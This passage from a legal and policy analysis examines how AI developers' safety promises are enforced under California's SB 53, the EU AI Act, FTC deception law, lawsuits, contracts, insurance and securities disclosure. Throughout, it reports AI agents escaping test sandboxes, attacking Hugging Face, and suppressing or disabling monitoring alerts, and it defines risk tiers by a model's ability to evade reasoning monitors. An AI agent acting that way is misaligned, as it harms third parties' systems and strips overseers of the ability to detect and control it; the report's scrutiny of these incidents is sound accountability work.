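The law's whistleblower protections don't cover many of the people who might notice a breach. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Legislators removed contractors, for example, although a contractor could have been the first to notice that Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off. An engineer with no responsibility for safety incidents doesn't qualify either, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

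From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about what covered employees have reported. Having almost no employee reports could mean that companies are following their frameworks or that employees are afraid to come forward, so we can't tell from the number alone whether the protections work.

### The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines tiers from 1 to 3 for every category except harmful manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory. A model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control, for example, if it performs about as well as an expert on long,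 complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its written reasoning.

In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The group also objected that OpenAI had not published an assessment of loss of control, even though its agents had recently escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

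OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI says the newer document explains how its practices under that framework fit the law. It had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the framework, but the Midas Project points out that the framework has no category for loss of control.

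OpenAI has a fairly good defence on the tiers themselves because of how its Frontier Governance Framework is worded. OpenAI writes that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory. It promises to publish "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but never expressly promises to publish a tier. Readers can also guess Astra's cyber tier, because the "Critical" rating describes much the same abilities as Tier 3.

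The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to defend. OpenAI's framework states, without qualification, that the company currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. OpenAI should have summarised any such assessment it made for Astra in the release report that SB 53 requires. If it made none, it may not have followed its own framework.

OpenAI could answer that it reported the substance under other headings. It disclosed in Astra's card that the model had become harder to monitor through its written reasoning, which is directly relevant to the definition of Tier 2. A court might accept this, since SB 53 requires a summary and doesn't prescribe its headings. But a reader who wanted to know whether OpenAI thought Astra could escape its control would have to infer the answer from evidence OpenAI compiled for other purposes.

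By 5 December 2026 the Attorney General had announced no action over the tiers. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office said it was investigating the Hugging Face incident and, more broadly, monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. It sued OpenAI over that incident in November, but the complaint's caption cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The lack of action on the tiers does not show that OpenAI complied, because an investigation can take many months and officials may have put the more serious incident first.

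The Midas Project found the alleged breach by comparing public documents. It could not check this way whether OpenAI secures model weights or screens staff as promised, so enforcement that depends on watchdogs will tend to focus on missing documents.

### How the EU route differs

In the EU, signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that refuses to sign or later withdraws must still meet its duties under the AI Act. Those duties are therefore much harder to escape than a voluntary promise.

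The European Commission also has more ways to investigate and intervene than California's Attorney General has under SB 53. Martino Lena writes that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's market access and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

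If a company's framework requires one week of safety testing and the company does exactly that, the Attorney General would have no case under SB 53's duty to follow the framework, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. The Commission could still ask whether one week was enough to meet the Act's duties and request further safeguards if it was not.

In practice the difference is smaller, because the Commission still depends heavily on companies' own definitions. Martino Lena gives an example from the card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of its dangerous abilities, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. This is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but the Code doesn't specify which method to use, so another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score.

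The Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic, though it seems close to doing so. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

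The companies may have a defence, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission might be unable to fine a company for an attack by a model that was still in testing. The Commission could still examine whether the company took proper account of the attack before putting a related model on the market. SB 53 has no general research exemption, and it requires companies to cover the internal use of frontier models in their frameworks.

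### The penalties compared with revenue

The table compares the maximum penalties for developers of three sizes. The revenue figures are invented, except for $500 million, which is California's threshold for a large developer. The last column assumes one euro equals one dollar.

| Annual revenue | California's maximum for one violation, as a share of revenue | Time the company takes to earn it | EU maximum fine |
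|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | About 18 hours | $15 million |
| $2 billion | 0.05% | About 4 hours | $60 million |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | About 26 minutes | $600 million |

California's maximum penalty doesn't increase with a company's size, so it matters least to the companies with the most capable models. For the largest company in the table, the EU's maximum penalty is 600 times as high.

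Keeping a promise can also cost far more than California's penalty. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI introduced monitoring after the attack that uses roughly 20 per cent more computing power. On a training run with $200 million of computing, that would cost about $40 million. If a company had promised such monitoring in its framework and cared only about money, a single $1 million penalty would not give it enough reason to keep the promise, even if it was certain to be caught.

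The total penalty could be much larger if a court found many violations, but SB 53 doesn't say how to count them. If a promised filter stayed off for 330 days, the company might have committed one violation or 330, so the maximum penalty could be anywhere from $1 million to $330 million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (SaferAI, 2025) notes that even what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The first court rulings on these questions will strongly affect whether the law deters large companies.

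A lawsuit can hurt a company in ways other than the fine. The company may have to hand over internal records, and a judge's finding that it broke its safety policy would be harder to dismiss than a watchdog's accusation. For now, these consequences probably give large developers more reason to comply than the fine does, but they depend on the Attorney General being willing to spend years on a case that might recover only $1 million.

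### Whether the law rewards vague policies

A company that is liable only for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vague rules that are hard to break. Suppose one developer promises to spend 500 hours trying to defeat its model's safeguards and spends 400, while a rival promises "appropriate testing" and spends 50. The first developer may have broken the law, even though it did eight times as much testing as its rival.

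OpenAI's framework shows how much depends on the wording:

| What OpenAI wrote, in substance | Could an outsider show a breach? |
|---|---|
| It will publish justifications for material changes within 30 days | Yes, by checking the dates |
| It will not deploy a model if the residual risk is above acceptable levels | Only with evidence of what OpenAI itself judged acceptable |
| It estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | With difficulty, because OpenAI decides what is practicable |
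| It "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | No, because it could ask nobody and still be consistent with this |

An earlier dispute shows how ambiguity can protect a company. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that under the Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the policy, but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, the company had clarified that it needed the extra safeguards only if the model could also operate independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI may always have intended this interpretation, but it published the clarification in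 the same report in which it declared that it had complied, so nobody could have held it to a clear rule beforehand.

OpenAI has also kept its legally required framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, which describes some practices that go beyond the law. The Attorney General might therefore be unable to penalise OpenAI for breaking a stricter promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. SB 53's ban on false statements offers some protection, because it covers a developer's statements about how it manages catastrophic risk wherever they appear.

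It is too early to say whether SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. In February 2026, soon after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the reasons it gave, such as competition and unclear thresholds, are enough to explain the decision without the law. A better test would compare the wording of many frameworks before and after 2026 and include developers too small to fall under the duty.

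Companies face fairly weak pressure to make specific commitments in the frameworks that California's law requires. A framework has to address all ten subjects, so a company can't protect itself by staying silent on internal use. Vague promises also earn less credit on scorecards such as SaferAI's, and a customer might prefer a supplier that commits itself. But a company can address a subject in one sentence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that existing frameworks vary substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability. The law therefore imposes quite different duties on companies that pose similar risks.

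Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring every large developer to publish, for each new model, at least its conclusion about each category of catastrophic risk and the evidence for it. This requirement would have prevented most of the dispute about OpenAI's tiers. It is also safer than writing particular tests into law, because tests go out of date faster than laws change.

Technical standards are easier to update because an expert body can revise them without a vote in the legislature. SB 53 already requires companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but it does not require them to meet any particular standard. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) gives SB 53 two out of five for accountability and argues that disclosure changes conduct only when combined with enforcement and performance standards. However, the experts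 best able to write standards often work for the companies that would have to meet them.

A regulator could also review each framework and return it if the promises were too vague to check. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in a report for the Carnegie Endowment that California has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be as it implements the law. The regulator would need enough expertise to recognise an empty promise, and might come under pressure to approve whatever the largest companies submit.

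Martino Lena proposes a less demanding approach for the EU, in which the AI Office would publish a list of the judgements developers have to make, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Each company would state and explain its choice on each one. The Office wouldn't dictate these choices, but it could see which company was consistently more lenient than the others.

Reviewing safety policies is the most direct remedy for vague promises, because it deals with them before anyone relies on them. Courts could support review by interpreting ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as they often do with insurance policies. However, the law would first have to set minimum content for safety policies, or companies might respond by promising less.

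### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

Another gap is SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, which California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said Governor Newsom should have signed his stricter 2024 bill instead.

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.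 It also wants stronger protection against models that bypass a developer's internal security.

The proposal would close a gap by covering an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt. But its definition of an incident is narrow. It would exclude an agent taking over OpenAI's own research computers, because no third party would be compromised. It would also exclude an agent shutting down a hospital's records system without reading any confidential information. Either event would be a useful warning that a developer can't control its model.

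OpenAI has a commercial interest in stricter rules that rivals would struggle to afford. It told Fortune (2026) that its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law requiring similar safeguards from everyone would impose those costs on its competitors too. OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to examine the proposal's details, and perhaps to exempt smaller companies from the most expensive duties, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. A company that had just lost control of its agents would also have good reason to want its rivals to monitor theirs.

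The request is mainly about which models and incidents the law covers. Extending the law this way would not, by itself, raise the $1 million maximum or let officials reject a vague framework.

### Proposals in Congress

OpenAI had made a broader proposal in June 2026. It suggested writing California's, New York's and Illinois's laws into a federal one, in a blueprint described by the Institute for Security and Technology. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that states have tended to pass modest bills that mirror industry practice, while the most demanding bills have failed. A federal law based on these state laws would extend developers' duty to follow their own frameworks, and the weaknesses of that duty, to the whole country.

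The main proposals now in Congress would go much further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three of them, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. They would not override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without a fixed standard, developers would find it harder to plan, and the regulator's decisions might be easier to challenge as arbitrary. A flexible test could still work better than a precise one that soon went out of date.

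Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to give officials clear evidence, whereas under SB 53 the Attorney General has to discover and prove a breach, often after release. Requiring approval would delay releases and might create a long queue if the regulator had too few experts. It would not by itself prevent an attack by a model that is still in testing.

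The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, deals with that problem most directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models before release and check whether staff were following the company's safety policies. It would also make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, so a victim such as Hugging Face could seek compensation without proving that the developer had broken a promise. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time given that several developers release new models within weeks of one another.

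## Deception law, liability, contracts and investor disclosure

Courts can hold developers to their safety promises without new federal legislation, because older laws against deception, negligence and fraud apply to AI companies as they do to sellers of cars or medicines. These laws can cover promises that SB 53 may not, such as those in a policy separate from the developer's legally required framework. But whoever sues must usually show that the promise misled people or that breaking it caused harm, not just that the company broke it.

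### When a safety statement is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the policy statement it issued in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company made a representation, or left out something that people needed to know to understand what it did say.
2. The representation or omission is likely to mislead people who interpret it reasonably.
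3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what those people choose or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "We test our agents in isolated environments and monitor them continuously." This is a representation of fact, and it would mislead a reasonable reader if the agents could reach the internet and nobody monitored them on weekends. It is harder to show that the claim matters to its audience. A hospital that gives an agent access to its records would care whether the developer can contain its own agents, but someone who asks a chatbot for recipes might not, and few consumers read system cards. The FTC would have a stronger case if the developer had repeated the claim in its advertising.

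Small changes in wording make a large difference to what the FTC would have to prove.

| What the developer writes | When it could be deceptive |
|---|---|
| "We monitor all our agents continuously" | Some agents ran without monitoring |
| "We plan to monitor all our agents by June" | The company had no such plan when it wrote this; missing the date is not enough |
| "We believe the risk is low" | The company did not believe it, or had no reasonable basis for the belief |
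| "We take safety seriously" | Almost never, because it is too vague to prove false |

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may deceive people if it then claims to have kept it, though the breach alone is not necessarily deceptive. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes "how we are meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments". "Working towards" could cover a commitment Anthropic has not yet met, so the specific claims further down the page would be easier to test.

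Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause would be a difficult case. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky admits that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. That admission would help prove that the promise was likely to mislead, but Anthropic could reply that the policy always allowed for changes. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, not only to people choosing careers.

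### How Facebook's broken promises led to a $5 billion penalty

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order against the company, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks that order. Its privacy case against Facebook shows how this works:

1. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken its privacy promises. For example, users could supposedly limit their information to friends, but apps that those friends used could still collect it.
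2. Facebook settled without paying a fine. The final order, issued in 2012, prohibited it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside assessments every two years for 20 years.
3. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, partly by misleading users about their control over their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its revenue for the previous year, and accepted stricter oversight.

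Facebook could not escape its duty under the order by rewriting its website. A similar order against an AI developer could prohibit false claims about how it contains and monitors its models, and require 20 years of outside checks.

However, the 2012 order did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The penalty came seven years after the order, and a frontier developer might release dozens of models in that time.

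The FTC's inquiries into AI developers are at a much earlier stage. In mid-October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how the company designs its models. Such demands do not mean the FTC has found a violation.

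The FTC might also be able to act against a developer that had said nothing false. A practice is "unfair" if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Customers could hardly have prevented an escaped agent from copying their data, but the FTC would still have to show that the injury was substantial.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

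California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, on 16 November 2026. In the complaint, his office objects in particular to OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated research environments) secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage.

The state alleges that both assurances were misleading. It says OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

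According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), California also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. This allegation shows how general law can cover commitments that fall outside SB 53, since OpenAI's designated framework under that law is a different document.

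The state makes two kinds of claim. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a statement was fraudulent, the state must show that it was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive or that anyone lost money. OpenAI's best defence may be that it was describing its general approach and never guaranteed that no agent would escape. Much will therefore depend on exactly what OpenAI said and when.

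The other claim is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the community shares. It does not depend on anything OpenAI said. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. California similarly stresses that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But to justify an order about the future, the state needs to show that the danger continues. The lead paint was still on people's walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days.

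The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, and press reports of the suit describe no claim under it. SB 53 may still play a part in the case, because the state can treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta had good reasons to rely mainly on older law, because courts have interpreted it for decades and it lets him seek both penalties and orders that change how OpenAI works.

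### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them disclosed

California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The gap alone does not prove deception. SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents, and those reports go to the state, not the public. OpenAI's silence about the others would be misleading if the company had implied that the 27 were a complete list, or that it rarely lost control of its agents. The two numbers might also cover different things. For example, OpenAI might have told officials about every agent that left its sandbox but told the public only about those that affected other organisations. A court would need to know what happened in each case and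 when OpenAI found out.

The larger number shows how much more officials can learn than the public, even when a company resists. California says OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with its subpoena of 30 September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as complaining that it received little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages about selected incidents.

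OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

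Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. This is relevant to whether OpenAI was careless, but it would not make a misleading statement true. OpenAI's improvements since July could persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary, but California points to OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

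### What California could win

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the practices, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total penalties depend almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation.

| If each of these is one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
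|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control incident | 80 | $400,000 |
| Action by an agent in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Person who saw a misleading statement (invented figure) | 1 million | $5 billion |

The first two numbers come from the state's allegations. Courts can reduce the penalty for each violation, but the total can still be very large if each misleading communication counts as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The state may therefore recover more in penalties by counting OpenAI's statements than by counting its incidents.

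An order could matter more than the financial penalty, as it did for Facebook. A judge could require OpenAI to keep its test environments isolated and prove to an outside party that its monitoring works. Each deliberate breach of the order would bring a further penalty, and OpenAI could not end these duties by changing its own policy.

### Private lawsuits

People other than officials can also enforce general law. The table shows who could act through each of the other routes and what they would have to prove.

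| Route | Who can act | What they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Private suit | Someone who suffered a loss or injury | That the company's wrongdoing caused it |
| Negotiated agreement | Normally only the parties | A breach of the agreed terms |
| Government contract | The purchasing agency; for false claims, also the Justice Department or a whistleblower | A breach, or a knowingly false statement that mattered to payment |
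| Insurance | The insurer | A material falsehood in the application, or a breach of the policy's conditions |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | A materially false or misleading statement; in many cases also intent or recklessness |

In the most ambitious private case, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November 2026. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the non-profits rely only on that law and ask for no money. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

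The non-profits' complaint relies heavily on warnings they say are true. For example, it cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The non-profits argue that companies cannot lawfully continue if they expect such harm and have no reliable way to prevent it.

Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, unlike the Attorney General, must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an advocacy group can meet this test if it spent resources, apart from the cost of suing, responding to a threat to its mission. The non-profits would then have to convince a judge that a court, rather than the legislature, should stop an industry. A judge could much more easily grant a narrower request, such as an order that each company run the monitoring it advertises.

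People injured by a product can make more conventional claims. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit in which a woman identified as Doe alleges that ChatGPT worsened her stalker's delusions. She also alleges that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up. Her claims include negligence, design defect and failure to warn. To prove negligence, she would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her harm.

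A published safety policy can help a plaintiff suing a company for negligence. If the company identified a danger, wrote down a precaution and then skipped it, a jury might conclude that the company knew the precaution was reasonable. Breaking an internal policy is evidence of negligence but does not automatically prove it.

Florida also combined these theories when it sued OpenAI in June 2026 for deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's Sam Altman personally liable. If that succeeded, executives would have a stronger reason to check what their companies say about safety.

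Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). According to Boone, the states claim that the chatbot harms children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. General law may therefore do more than the frontier AI laws to address the kinds of harm that belong in an impact assessment.

### OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California

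A business customer can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the supplier's safety promises into the contract. For example, a hospital could require its supplier to keep named safeguards running and report any failure within three days. If the supplier broke these terms, the hospital could cancel the contract without proving deception. But suppliers' standard terms usually cap damages, and a small hospital has little power to negotiate.

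State governments have more bargaining power. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have challenged the change because he oversees the state's charities. He agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI accepted that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. It also kept a safety committee under the non-profit foundation, with the power to stop a model's release.

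This is stronger than an ordinary voluntary commitment because OpenAI made it to a named official and cannot simply rewrite it. But a breach could be very hard to prove, because Bonta might need minutes or emails to show that directors had put profit first. The committee could also leave its power unused without breaking the agreement. The power to stop a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either, because OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved.

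Outsiders have even less influence over the agreement. A coalition of more than 60 California civic groups has urged Bonta to revisit it, according to the Economic Security Project. Their main concern is control of the charity's assets. Like the coalition, people worried about safety can petition the Attorney General but have no clear right to enforce the memorandum themselves.

### Government contracts and insurance

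An agency that buys a model can make a safeguard a condition of the contract and withhold payment if the developer does not provide it. If the developer knowingly lied about the safeguard to get paid, the federal False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its loss. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

The Justice Department has already applied this law to technical safety claims. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle a case brought by a former employee, which alleged that the company had misrepresented the cybersecurity of products it sold to federal agencies. An AI engineer who knew that promised monitoring did not exist could have a similar reason to come forward, whereas under SB 53 the engineer could only report it.

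This route is limited to what the government chooses to require. An agency that cares most about price might accept the developer's standard terms, and a new administration could drop a safety condition from future contracts.

Insurance can make a promise enforceable before anyone is hurt. If an insurer believes that good monitoring reduces the yearly chance of a $100 million claim from 4 to 1 per cent, it could charge a developer with good monitoring $3 million less a year. A developer that lied about its monitoring would risk losing its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy because the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, an extra check on people logging in. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

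This works best for moderate losses that happen often enough for insurers to estimate them. In a revised share-offering document quoted in the non-profits' complaint, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If no insurer would pay for most of the damage, premiums would give a developer little reason to prevent it.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

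A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and risks in a registration statement. People who buy the shares in the offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in that document, generally without proving that the company meant to mislead them. When they sue over later statements to the market, they usually must prove intent or recklessness.

Regulators have used securities law against misleading safety claims before. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the findings.

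Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

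These warnings protect Anthropic more than they bind it. An investor who had read that safety measures might fall behind would struggle to claim later that the company had hidden that risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators but will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If his reading is right, investors would have little basis to sue Anthropic for refusing to slow down on its own.

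A warning can still mislead if a company describes something that has already happened as merely possible. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook for describing misuse of its users' data this way. Anthropic warned in its filing that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". A shareholder could object if Anthropic had concealed serious cases of this, though it had publicly disclosed several incidents before filing.

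Securities law also protects investors, while many safety disclosures are meant to protect other people. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic wrote little about risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The 200,000 delayed doctor's visits in the earlier example would matter to a shareholder only if they threatened the business.

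Anthropic's corporate structure only partly corrects this. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its public purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, while the founders' company has 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

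### Whether lawsuits teach companies to say less

Suppose two developers each lose control of their agents 80 times. One publishes 27 of the incidents and describes its safeguards in detail, while the other publishes nothing and makes no promises. Only the first has made statements that a prosecutor can compare with the facts. Company lawyers may therefore advise their clients to say less, which would leave the public worse informed.

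The California case gives this objection some force, because the state uses OpenAI's own reports about weak monitoring as evidence against the company. The non-profits go further by using executives' warnings that the non-profits themselves consider accurate. Telling the truth protects a company from a deception claim but not from this kind of suit.

There are two good replies. The first is that a developer that says nothing can still be liable for negligence, nuisance or an unfair practice, so silence offers only partial protection. The second is that liability makes the statements developers still publish more believable. The State of AI argues that Anthropic risked little by talking about existential risk, and even benefited from it as marketing, until the company repeated the claims in a prospectus, where a false statement could lead to legal liability. This is a fair point about outright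 falsehoods, but a long list of possible disasters carries little legal risk, and readers may learn little from it about which ones the company expects.

Mandatory disclosure answers the objection best when the law requires countable facts. If every developer had to publish each loss-of-control incident under one definition, neither company in the example could benefit from staying quiet. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have disclosed only 27 incidents when it knew of more than 80. Mandatory disclosure works less well for judgements, such as how likely a model is to escape control, because a company can satisfy the rule with pages of cautious text.

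Legislators could protect candid judgements separately. SB 53 already excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Congress went further in 1998, when companies feared that talking openly about year-2000 computer faults would invite lawsuits. It passed a law that protected many good-faith statements about the faults and limited private opponents' use of certain disclosures as evidence, but did not stop government enforcement.

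A similar rule for AI could protect what a developer volunteers beyond its legal duties, while leaving officials free to use it. The rule would make some victims' cases harder to prove, since the developer often holds the only other evidence. Victims should therefore still be able to demand the underlying logs, and a developer that withheld them should lose the protection.
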